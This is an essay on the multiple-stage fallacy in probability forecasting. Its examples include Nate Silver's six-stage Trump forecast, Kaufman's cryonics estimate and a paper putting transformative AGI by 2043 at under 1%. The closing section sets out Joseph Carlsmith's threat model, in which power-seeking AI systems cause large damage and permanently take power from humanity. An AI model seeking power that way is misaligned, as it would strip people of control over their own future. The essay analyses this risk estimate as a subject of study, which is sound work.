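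Thinking about the steps first made little difference to the doctors' answers. Arkes and colleagues gave the childbirth problem to another 64 obstetricians and asked them to estimate the chance of each of the two steps before the overall chance. In this order, 70% of answers put the overall chance at or above the chance of one of the steps, compared with 75% in the original order, a difference that chance could easily explain. The new order also did not bring the overall estimates closer to the product of the two steps; on average they were 18 points above it. Arkes and colleagues conclude that the doctors did not know the multiplication rule or did not recognise when to use it.

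People can also have difficulty remembering the probabilities of the single events. In a second experiment with marbles, Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids for the probabilities of the single draws. With these aids, people overestimated joint events less, and their answers fitted multiplication better.

A forecaster who writes down the probability of each part and multiplies them avoids the conjunction fallacy, since a product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors. This makes the estimates consistent with one another but not necessarily accurate. The obstetricians in the original childbirth study put the chance that the baby would turn at anywhere from 2% to 93%, and the chance of a vaginal delivery after that at 15% to 100%. Even if they had all multiplied correctly, most of their answers could have been far from the truth.

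Splitting a question can also introduce its own error. If the noise model is right, people underestimate very likely steps. Suppose a plan has six steps, each with a true chance of 90% given that the earlier ones have succeeded, so the whole plan has a 53% chance. With d at 5%, the average estimate for each step is 86%, and multiplying the six estimates gives 40%. A direct estimate for the whole plan would average 53%, because the noise hardly affects probabilities near 50%. Splitting works better for three steps at 50% each, because the noise leaves the average estimate for each step unchanged. The product is then the correct 12.5%, while the direct estimate averages about 16%.

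The error goes the other way if a forecaster adds up the probabilities of separate routes to an outcome. In experiments, people's estimates for several mutually exclusive possibilities regularly add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and the excess grows with the number of possibilities. In the noise model, each route after the first adds d to the excess. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 30% and six mutually exclusive routes lead to it. If d is 5%, a direct estimate averages 32%, but the estimates for the six routes add up to 57%.

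## Nate Silver's six stages for Donald Trump's nomination

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", split the race into six hurdles, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference website, lists:

1. Free-for-all
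2. Heightened scrutiny
3. Iowa and New Hampshire
4. Winnowing
5. Delegate accumulation
6. Endgame

Iowa and New Hampshire vote first. Candidates then collect delegates state by state, and the delegates choose the nominee at a summer convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each of six stages. Multiplying 50% across all six gives a 1.6% chance of winning the nomination, or about 2%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. At 50% each, the remaining two stages implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put his chance at 75%. He won, and Silver's forecast became Yudkowsky's main example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

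The criticism is mostly of how Silver divided the 2% among the stages. Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. A forecaster could have given Trump a 2% chance overall and a 75% chance of passing the last two stages if he reached them, by putting his chance of passing the first four at 2.7%, or about 40% per stage. Silver's numbers imply 6.25% for the first four stages and 25% for the last two.

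The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver. In March, bettors knew Trump's margins of victory and which rivals remained. Silver's 50% had to cover every way Trump might get that far, including narrow wins. Some of the gap between 25% and 75% may therefore reflect later news.

### Yudkowsky's three charges

Yudkowsky first argues that forecasters don't properly condition later stages on earlier successes. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won several states. Silver knew about conditional probability, but Yudkowsky thinks people update less on a success they imagine than on one they see.

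The second charge is that people avoid the high probabilities that conditioning requires. A 75% chance in March meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of surviving the convention. Someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to give numbers this high. If a forecaster never goes above 80%, any outcome with ten required stages gets at most 11%, and a sceptic can always lower that further by adding stages.

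*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, has an example with 24 required parts. If the correct probability of the whole is 90%, the parts must average 99.6% each. Someone who gives each part 95%, which already sounds confident, gets 29% for all 24 together.

The third charge is that forecasters ignore routes outside the list. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth stage separately. Suppose he had a 50% chance of winning enough delegates outright and, if he fell short, a 50% chance of winning at the convention. Once he had passed the first four stages, his chance of the nomination would be 75% instead of 25%, and the whole forecast would rise from 1.6% to 4.7%. Yudkowsky did not think omitted routes played a critical role in Silver's forecast, though he had often seen them matter elsewhere.

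### How each success changes the odds

An invented example shows how much the first criticism could matter. Suppose that in August 2015 Trump's support was either durable, with a 90% chance of carrying him through each stage, or short-lived, with a 40% chance. If there was a 20% probability that it was durable, his chance of passing the first stage was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%, as in Silver's forecast. Each stage he passed would then raise the probability that his support was durable.

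| Stage | Probability of durable support before the stage | Chance of passing it | Chance of passing every stage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% | 20% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% | 13% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% | 11% |

Trump's chance of winning the nomination is 11%, seven times the result of multiplying six 50% estimates. If he passes the first four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market's figure.

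The correction is larger when the two possibilities are further apart. If Trump's chance at each stage had been either 55% or 45%, with both equally likely, he would again have had a 50% chance of passing the first stage but only a 1.8% chance of passing all six, and a forecaster would have learned very little from four successes.

*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) uses the same idea to defend people who overestimate joint events in experiments. A burglar must pick ten locks to open a safe and has a 90% chance with each, so his chance of opening it is about 35%, but people tend to guess much higher. Anyone who watched him pick nine locks would conclude that he was very good and would expect him to pick the tenth. If his chance per lock were equally likely to be 80% or 100%, he would have a 55% chance of opening the safe, and a 98% chance of picking the tenth lock once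 he had picked the other nine. This defence works only if the burglar's skill is uncertain. It doesn't explain Bar-Hillel's results, because her players knew what was in the bag and had nothing to learn from earlier draws.

### Silver's own account

In May 2016, Silver reviewed his error. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* lists five lessons from his review, none of which concerns multiplying stages. Silver thought that most of the problem may have been the lack of a statistical model. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) explains that FiveThirtyEight had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so there was little history to build a model from.

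Silver also said he had over-learned a lesson from the previous presidential race. He had criticised experts for dismissing the candidate Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), an online discussion of his review, quotes a passage in which Silver calls a 2% or 5% chance too low for Trump but considers 10% or 15% entirely appropriate.

One calculation behind the higher figure uses the record of earlier candidates whom Silver considered similar to Trump. There were six or eight of them, depending on whom one counts, and all had lost. If a forecaster starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight.

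The answer depends on that starting assumption. A reader of election forecaster Sam Wang's blog pointed out that with about 16 candidates, one could start from an average chance of 1 in 16. If that estimate carries the weight of 16 past candidates with one winner, eight more failures lower it to 1 in 24, or about 4%. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, objects that such an estimate requires judgment and that a figure of 10% to 12% only looks rigorous. He doubts that Silver would have revised the 2% if Trump had lost. Wang had relied on polls in January and writes in *Did data journalism lose* that Trump's nomination was nearly inevitable by early February.

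Silver raised his estimate during the campaign. According to Morris, he still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January, but that was about twice what his original stage estimates implied. Iowa had not voted yet, so at least four of the six stages remained, and four stages at 50% each give 6.25%.

### What one surprising result can show

Trump's nomination is some evidence against the 2% forecast, because it was six times as probable if the right figure was 12% rather than 2%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now give the 12% figure an 86% probability. But someone who had been 90% confident in the 2% figure should still be 60% confident in it.

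A loss for Trump would have told us much less, because its probability is 98% under one figure and 88% under the other. The forecast would also have attracted little attention, since people remember the forecasts that fail spectacularly. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will produce some of these. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 50 independent events a 2% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them happens.

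Even if 2% was too low, the result doesn't show why. Silver could have guessed the same figure directly, without any stages, if he had underestimated Trump's chances.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, or freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had multiplied the chances of the necessary steps, and Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

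He pointed out that his estimates had been conditional from the start, and that his figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also considered what success at the early steps would imply. If technology had advanced far enough to scan a frozen brain, computers would probably be cheap and powerful, so the cost of simulating that brain would be unlikely to be an obstacle. Kaufman agreed that it is hard to update fully on imagined successes, and saw this as a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

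In response to the objection about omitted routes, he said he saw only one realistic path to revival. He gave the main alternative, physically reviving the body, a chance of less than 0.1% because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are toxic. He conceded part of the charge about moderate probabilities, since his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had passed a threshold he had set in advance.

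Kaufman also defended the general method, citing conversion funnels as a success. An online shop might find that 20% of visitors look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket, and half of those pay, so 1% of visitors buy something. Kaufman reports that such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a shop can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so its rates are already conditional. Silver couldn't do this because he had no group of candidates like Trump who had survived four stages.

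### Omitted routes or underestimated dependence

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post by AronT on the forum LessWrong, argues that most discussions exaggerate the importance of routes to the outcome that the listed steps leave out. In many arguments, the outcome is unlikely unless nearly all the listed steps happen, so the other routes add little. AronT thinks the larger error is underestimating how strongly the steps depend on one another. AronT is about 75% confident that the post is largely correct.

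One reason is that the same general beliefs influence the estimate for every step. Reviewers of a report on AI takeover gave correlated answers, which seem to illustrate this. A person who believes that party leaders usually get their way will give an outsider low odds at every stage of a nomination race. If the outsider passes several stages, that belief is probably wrong, and the estimates for the remaining stages should rise.

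AronT adds that a forecaster often makes these estimates because somebody else disagrees. Each success is then evidence for the other person's view, even if the forecaster doesn't understand that view. AronT compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. The trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even after analyzing each company separately.

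In the examples above, adding a route around the sixth stage tripled Silver's forecast, and dependence between the stages multiplied it by seven. Both figures come from invented assumptions, so they show only that either error could be large. Dependence can also be negative. When weaker candidates drop out, their supporters may unite behind the leader's strongest rival, so success at one stage makes the next one harder.

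### Logical inductors

AronT supports the argument with a mathematical result about logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe such a reasoner as a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

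In an example from *Logical Induction* (2016), a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each share once the proof is known. The trader's total profit grows without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

The result combines two properties of logical inductors. If a fast program produces an endless list of provable statements, a logical inductor learns to give them high probabilities, however hard the proofs are. And if a logical inductor assumes that a further statement is true, it behaves like a logical inductor with that statement as an additional axiom.

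A fast program can produce an endless list of statements that are consistent with the axioms but may be impossible to prove. If the reasoner assumes they are true, they count as axioms, and it learns to trust the list as it would a list of theorems. The probability it gives the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, therefore approaches 100% as the list goes on, even if it would have given each statement a low probability on its own.

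The theorem covers the long run and doesn't specify how many successes the reasoner needs, so it can't be used to calculate Trump's chance of passing the fifth stage. A whole list can also be improbable even when its later items are very likely given the earlier successes. For instance, with a single unknown success rate, the chance of the next success can approach 100% as successes accumulate, while the chance of an unbroken run still falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

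### Listing too many routes

The opposite error is to list many separate ways an outcome could happen and overestimate the probability of each, which makes the outcome look nearly certain. Suppose a critic of a planned merger lists 12 problems that could each stop it and gives each a 20% chance. If the problems are independent, these estimates imply a 93% chance that the merger fails. If the correct figure for each is 5%, the chance of failure is 46%. It is lower still if the problems tend to occur together, for example because a fall in the share price would cause most of them.

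People rarely write this calculation down. They more often call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and leave readers to assume that the total probability is high.

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage can be the same calculation as combining the chances of each way to fail. Silver's six stages are also six ways for Trump to lose, and if each has a 50% chance of stopping him, there is a 98.4% chance that at least one will. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, one character argues that two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful for people to correct, and that developers are bound to get some of them wrong. The other replies that one could have "proved" in the same way that AI would never generate good pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right at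 once. Those problems were not independent, and image generators now exist. The reply shows that a long list of possible failures isn't enough to establish a high risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

### Testing for a general bias

To find out whether stage-by-stage forecasts are too low in general, researchers would need a large set of them, chosen before anyone knew the results. Suppose the set contains 100 forecasts of 2% on unrelated subjects. About two of the events should happen if the forecasts are accurate, and about ten if the right figure is 10%. Six or more events would be strong evidence of bias, because the chance of seeing that many is 1.5% if the forecasts are accurate and 94% if the right figure is 10%. A hundred forecasts about one election would be much less informative, since a single surprise could make many of them wrong at once.

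The same data could help separate Yudkowsky's three charges. If later stages estimated at 50% happen 75% of the time once the earlier stages have happened, forecasters are not conditioning enough or are avoiding high numbers. If outcomes often happen without all the listed stages, forecasters are leaving out routes to them. To test whether splitting the question makes forecasts less accurate, researchers could also ask a random half of the forecasters to estimate the outcome directly and compare the two groups' accuracy.

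Nobody seems to have published such a test. AronT had seen several claims that multiplying stages gives low answers in practice, but no good evidence for them. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for training and testing AI forecasters, instructs them to work through chains of conditional probabilities and "at least one" questions step by step. It also warns that "a guess run through a formula is still a guess". Records of these calculations and the actual outcomes would be suitable data for a test.

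Yuan, Alur and colleagues' *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), which may be the closest study, checked an AI system's forecasts on 1,587 questions with known outcomes. It tested whether probabilities added up to 100%, both for an event and its opposite and for a full set of alternatives, and whether a narrower event ever got a higher probability than a broader one that included it. It did not test products of the probabilities of conditional stages.

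Their results do show that consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Adjusting the numbers just enough to remove every inconsistency improved the score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also removed every inconsistency but made the score 4% worse. The best method, a model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, improved the score by 9.3% but left some inconsistencies.

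## Ten required steps to transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, multiplies ten estimates to forecast a technology that did not yet exist. Its deadline was 20 years away, while the race in Nate Silver's forecast ended within a year. At the time, Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI product at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an essay contest on the future of AI run by the foundation Open Philanthropy.

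Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The contest set a higher bar, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call transformative AGI. The AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, which they take to mean under $25 an hour. A superhuman AI that costs too much to run would not count, and neither would a cheap one that is brilliant at some jobs but useless at others.

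The table lists their ten steps. Each estimate is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded, and the last column gives the running product of the estimates.

| Step | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
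| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

"AI-caused delay" means that a very intelligent but expensive AI might warn people to slow down. The 70% for war is the chance of avoiding a war that delays transformative AGI beyond 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that most wars, pandemics and depressions would not cause such a delay, and they count only those that would. The last five steps have a combined chance of 38%, so most of the improbability comes from the first five.

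The estimate also depends heavily on the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, about a hundred times their figure for 2043.

### How sensitive the result is

The geometric mean of the ten estimates is about 58%, so ten steps at 58% each would give the same product. Ten steps at 75% each would give 5.6%, and ten at 85% would give 20%.

The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. With ten steps, a 10% chance requires the conditional probabilities to average 79%, and a 45% chance requires them to average 92%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that getting above 10% requires unreasonably high estimates, but an average of 79% is not obviously unreasonable.

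Some disagreements hardly affect the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a 10% chance of a severe depression within 20 years and thought that about half of such depressions would delay transformative AI past 2043. One critic thought only one in ten would. Using the critic's figure raises the estimated chance of avoiding such a delay from 95% to 99%, which changes the final result from 0.40% to 0.42%.

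The third step matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations per second, and allowed for early AGI needing anywhere from a ten-thousandth of that to 10,000 times as much. Several critics thought the brain estimate was far too high. Sanders was open to lowering it, and calculated that cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the third step's probability by 10 to 20 percentage points and bring the final result to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

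Sanders argued that the low result comes from uncertainty about each step, and that critics who expect rapid progress are more confident. This argument holds only if the uncertainties are independent, and a general misjudgment of AI progress could affect all ten estimates at once.

Suppose the table is equally likely to be too pessimistic about every step or too optimistic about every step. In the first case, the right odds for each step are twice as high, so 60% becomes 75%. In the second, they are half as high, so 60% becomes 43%. Averaged over the two cases, each step's probability stays within about two percentage points of its value in the table, and multiplying the averages still gives 0.4%. But the true joint probability is 3.3% in the first case and 0.02% in the second, which averages 1.7%.

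### Links that make later steps more likely

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the multiple-stage fallacy in the paper. Their main defence is that they estimated each step given success at the earlier ones, and their best example is the production of chips and power. If AI could do most human jobs for less than $25 an hour, companies would have a strong reason to build chip factories and power stations much faster. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore give this step 46%, and report that their unconditional estimate would be much lower. If that estimate were 10%, for instance, using it would reduce the final result from 0.4% to 0.09%.

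They also reached the 46% by averaging over a wide range of possible computing needs. The third step depends on the same need, because an AI that needs less computing is cheaper to run and requires fewer chips. Success at the third step is therefore evidence that the need is low.

Suppose, for illustration, that the need is equally likely to be low or high. If it is low, the third step has a 30% chance of success and the fifth has an 80% chance. If it is high, the chances are 2% and 10%. The averages are 16% and 45%, close to the figures in the table. Multiplying them gives 7%, but the true chance that both steps succeed is 12%, because success at the third step raises the chance of the fifth from 45% to 76%.

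Conditioning on earlier successes is harder when the steps overlap in time. One critic argued that in a world with cheap AI for nearly every job, the probability of having the chips and power would be much higher than 46%. Sanders replied that people must build the chips before they can train the AI, so the finished AI cannot help build them. He conditioned on earlier AI, such as narrower systems or an AGI that is still expensive. The critic answered that a world on course for transformative AGI by 2043 would have very useful AI by 2030 or 2035, early enough to speed up research and construction.

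Sanders agreed that such systems would help, but he expected them to continue the existing acceleration from better software tools, not add much to it. He thought that automating half the work of OpenAI's staff, then about 400 people, would let them do the work of 800, which would be useful but not revolutionary. Other parts of the work, such as getting enough chips for experiments, would become bottlenecks. In a standard economic model where labour and capital contribute equally, making labour four times as productive only doubles output.

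Sanders and one of his main critics both thought they probably disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. If early systems can automate most research, success at the first step makes the next four much more likely. But if chips, factories and real-world tests still limit the speed of progress, the later steps remain uncertain.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that readers who consider some steps strongly correlated set the probabilities of those steps to 100%. This works if success at one step practically guarantees the others. Another critic regarded better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better robot control as parts of a single trend, which would drive and benefit from chip production. If that trend has a 16% chance of going far enough by 2043, and doing so guarantees all five technical steps, the final probability after applying the paper's risks of derailment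 is 6%, or 15 times the original figure.

### Progress that raises the risk of derailment

Some links between the steps are negative. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the approach of transformative AGI would increase the risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics, though they expect a lower risk from natural pandemics. Ignoring this negative dependence makes the result too high. Suppose the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation and by war are 85% each in an ordinary world but 70% each in a world close to transformative AGI. Using 85% for both would give a final result of 0.59% instead of 0.40%.

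Error in this direction is limited, because even a forecaster who ignored all five risks of derailment would get only 1.1%, 2.7 times the paper's figure. The positive links among the technical steps can change the result by much more.

It is debatable whether rapid progress raises or lowers the probability of strict regulation. Rapid progress may provoke strict rules, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect. But strict rules would also slow research and chip production, so rapid progress is evidence that governments have not imposed them. Suppose there is a 30% chance of strict rules early on, and that they would halve the chance that all five technical steps succeed. If those steps do succeed, the probability that there were strict rules falls to 18%.

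War raises a similar problem. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could have disrupted the supply for years. One critic pointed out that the fifth step assumes an enormous expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Success at that step should lower the risk that war derails progress. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the paper's estimate might depend too much on where factories stood in 2023.

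The same critic found the order of the steps confusing. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to derail anything afterwards. Sanders explained that the first five estimates assume no derailment, while the last five give the chance that nothing derails a world otherwise on course, so a pandemic in 2025 can count as a derailment.

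This makes the multiplication valid only if the first five estimates leave out every delay the last five cover. A forecaster counts the same risk twice if they give the algorithms step 60% partly because governments might restrict research, and then lower the forecast again for regulation.

Sanders also connected the risk of derailment to how late transformative AGI would otherwise arrive. A two-year delay is enough to miss the deadline if it would otherwise arrive in 2042, but even a long war might not matter if it would otherwise arrive in 2033. Someone who finds the technical steps easier than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do should therefore also give the last five steps higher probabilities.

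### Steps that may not be necessary

Multiplying the probabilities gives too low a figure if the list includes steps that the outcome does not need. Critics questioned three of the ten steps. Dropping faster learning raises the result to 1.0%, dropping robots raises it to 0.67%, and dropping the growth in chips and power raises it to 0.87%. Dropping all three raises it to 3.6%.

Critics saw no reason why AI would have to learn faster than humans, who train for many years, to meet a deadline 20 years away. Developers can also run thousands of copies in parallel and, once one has learned a skill, transfer it to the rest. Sanders agreed that learning speed would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed in 2023. But if it arrived in 2038, it would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job. He also doubted that copies could replace experience in jobs where feedback is slow or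 expensive. A chief executive, for example, spends years building relationships with customers, suppliers and employees.

Transformative AI requires robots partly by definition, since much human work is physical. One critic objected that we must know how good the AI is to say how good the robots must be. A very capable AI might manage with existing machines, while a weaker one might need bodies better than ours. Sanders thought that existing robots could not do most physical jobs even with human-level AI in control. His evidence was that companies rarely use remotely operated robots, although many people around the world would operate them for $1 an hour. But this is evidence about robots in 2023, and a better AI could help design better ones.

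One critic thought the world probably already had enough chip production capacity for AGI by 2043. Sanders answered that he was not 100% sure of this, so he gave the chip step a probability. That reply is fair if the step means "enough chips for whatever the AI turns out to need", but not if it means "a massive increase in production", because transformative AGI might then arrive without that increase.

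A looser definition of the outcome would also remove steps. Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities to AI as smart as humans, or to AI that more than doubled the size of the world economy. The 0.4% applies only to AI that can do nearly every job for $25 an hour, and several critics cared more about the outcomes Sanders named, or about AI able to take control from people.

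### Difficulties counted more than once

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence that AI may have trouble learning from the real world. One critic replied that their other steps already explained this slow progress. If the algorithms of 2023 were not good enough and the computers were much too small, self-driving cars would have struggled even if learning speed were no obstacle. The same slow progress should not lower the estimates for all three steps as though it were three separate pieces of evidence.

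Sanders compared self-driving with the board game Go, which an AI can learn quickly because a computer can simulate the game exactly and tell who has won. Simulated traffic is less accurate, and finding out whether a manoeuvre is dangerous takes test drivers or real accidents. This difference supports treating learning as a separate step, but it doesn't show how much of the delay in self-driving came from learning and how much from algorithms or computers.

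The critic also used self-driving to test the computing estimate. If driving takes a tenth of the brain's computing, and a brain does at least 10^20 operations per second, a car should need about 10^19. According to the critic, the self-driving cars of 2023 used about 10^14, or 100,000 times fewer. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate much. He thought the cars still learned far more slowly than people and performed badly in unfamiliar cities and rare situations, and that matching people in these ways might take much more computing.

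Two steps can overlap without causing an error. An AI that does human work for less than $25 an hour must already have suitable algorithms, so the third step partly includes the first. The chain rule accounts for this overlap as long as the 16% is the chance of low costs given that the algorithms exist.

A more serious problem arises when success at one step can make up for failure at another. One critic compared the forecast to adding five independent, normally distributed quantities. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but their sum has a 50% chance of being above average. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. The critic answered that this does not help, because the chain rule still gives the probability that every step succeeds, which is not the event being forecast.

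In AI, better algorithms can compensate for slower chips. Suppose costs must fall 10,000-fold, and that software and hardware are each equally likely to improve efficiency by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, independently of each other. Requiring at least a 100-fold improvement from both gives a 44% chance of success. But a 1,000-fold gain in one and a 10-fold gain in the other would also be enough, and including those cases raises the chance to 67%.

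The third step does combine software and hardware in this way, and the critic withdrew part of the objection after reading that section more closely. It was then less clear what the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for learning measured. Sanders described the 60% as the chance of algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with "realistic amounts of time and compute". But time and compute also appear in the second, third and fifth steps. Readers can hardly check for double counting without knowing how much time and compute the first step assumes.

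### Events that could speed up progress

The last five steps cover events that could slow AI down, but no step covers events that could speed it up. One critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, key scientific discoveries by an expensive AGI, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment. If each independently has a 5% chance of putting the world on course for transformative AGI by 2043, the chance that at least one does is 14%. The critic added this to the original figure and got a total of about 14%.

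That calculation assumes that nothing can derail an accelerated world. If the paper's 38% chance of avoiding derailment applies to these worlds as well, the total is 5.7%. The calculation also assumes independence, but a race between governments and a boom in investment would probably occur together, which lowers the chance that at least one of them happens.

The 5% figures were illustrative. The critic accepted that speeding progress up enough may be much harder than slowing it down, since a world that misses the deadline might miss it by decades. But even a 1% chance for each event raises the final result to 1.5% if derailment is still possible, and to 3.3% if it is not. Sanders acknowledged that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly assigned these possibilities any probability, and thought it very reasonable to assign them some.

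The same event can also both help and hinder AI progress. One critic saw perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The forecast has a step for the harm a war could do to AI progress, but forecasters would have to include any benefit in their earlier estimates, where they may easily forget it.

### Simulating dates

Each of the ten steps covers only whether something happens by 2043, but the exact date often matters for the next step, as in Sanders's example of an AGI in 2038. A forecaster can instead simulate the dates. In each run, a program draws a duration for each milestone, adds up the durations of those that must happen in sequence, and checks whether the last one arrives before the deadline. The timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, includes a model of this kind, which adds up the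 time AI needs to pass several milestones on the way to a superhuman programmer.

A simulation tracks the dates, but the modeller still has to decide how the times are related. Suppose three milestones must happen in sequence, and each is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 15 years. The table compares independent times with times that are always equal.

| Deadline | Independent times | Equal times |
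|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 15% | 33% |
| 40 years | 96% | 67% |

Positive correlation between the times the steps take makes very short and very long totals more likely. It therefore raises the chance of meeting an early deadline and lowers the chance of meeting a late one. Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AGI well after 2043 and draws the time for each step independently. If one cause, such as the general speed of AI research, affects all the times, the forecaster's probability of transformative AGI by 2043 will be too low.

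If the times are independent, the chain rule also gives 15% for the 20-year deadline. The first milestone is certain to arrive in time, the second has a 67% chance, and the third has a 22% chance if the second does arrive in time. But the 67% and 22% are averages over all the possible dates of the earlier milestones, and few people could estimate those averages without a calculation.

### Scoring the forecast

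Nobody can score the 0.4% forecast yet, because as of October 2026 the deadline is more than 16 years away. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, but this does not refute the forecast, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning advances well before transformative AGI.

As with Trump's nomination, we would learn much less if the event didn't happen than if it did. If transformative AGI has not arrived by 2043, that will barely favour the 0.4% estimate over the judges' lowest figure of 10%, whereas its arrival by then would favour the 10% by 25 to 1.

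The separate steps are also hard to score, because each estimate applies only if the earlier steps succeed. If nobody invents the algorithms, there will be no outcome to check the second step's 40% estimate against.

Sanders did give some earlier signs that would change his mind, all about self-driving by 2030. He would become more pessimistic about AGI if self-driving taxis still struggled with crowded car parks and rare situations. Taxis operating across the United States but rarely elsewhere would fit his existing view. He would become much more optimistic if self-driving systems could quickly learn the unfamiliar signs and rules of new places, and so spread rapidly between countries.

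## Joseph Carlsmith's six premises on AI takeover

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast whether a technology will arrive, but not what it will do afterwards. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, multiplied six estimates to forecast how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Because power helps with almost any goal, they might seek it even if nobody intended them to.

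Each estimate in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
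| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The sixth premise is needed because someone might think a future run by AI would be good.

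Carlsmith called his 5% estimate highly unstable. It varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and between about 1% and 40% when he entered low or high probabilities for every premise. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not revise the probabilities for the six premises in the report.

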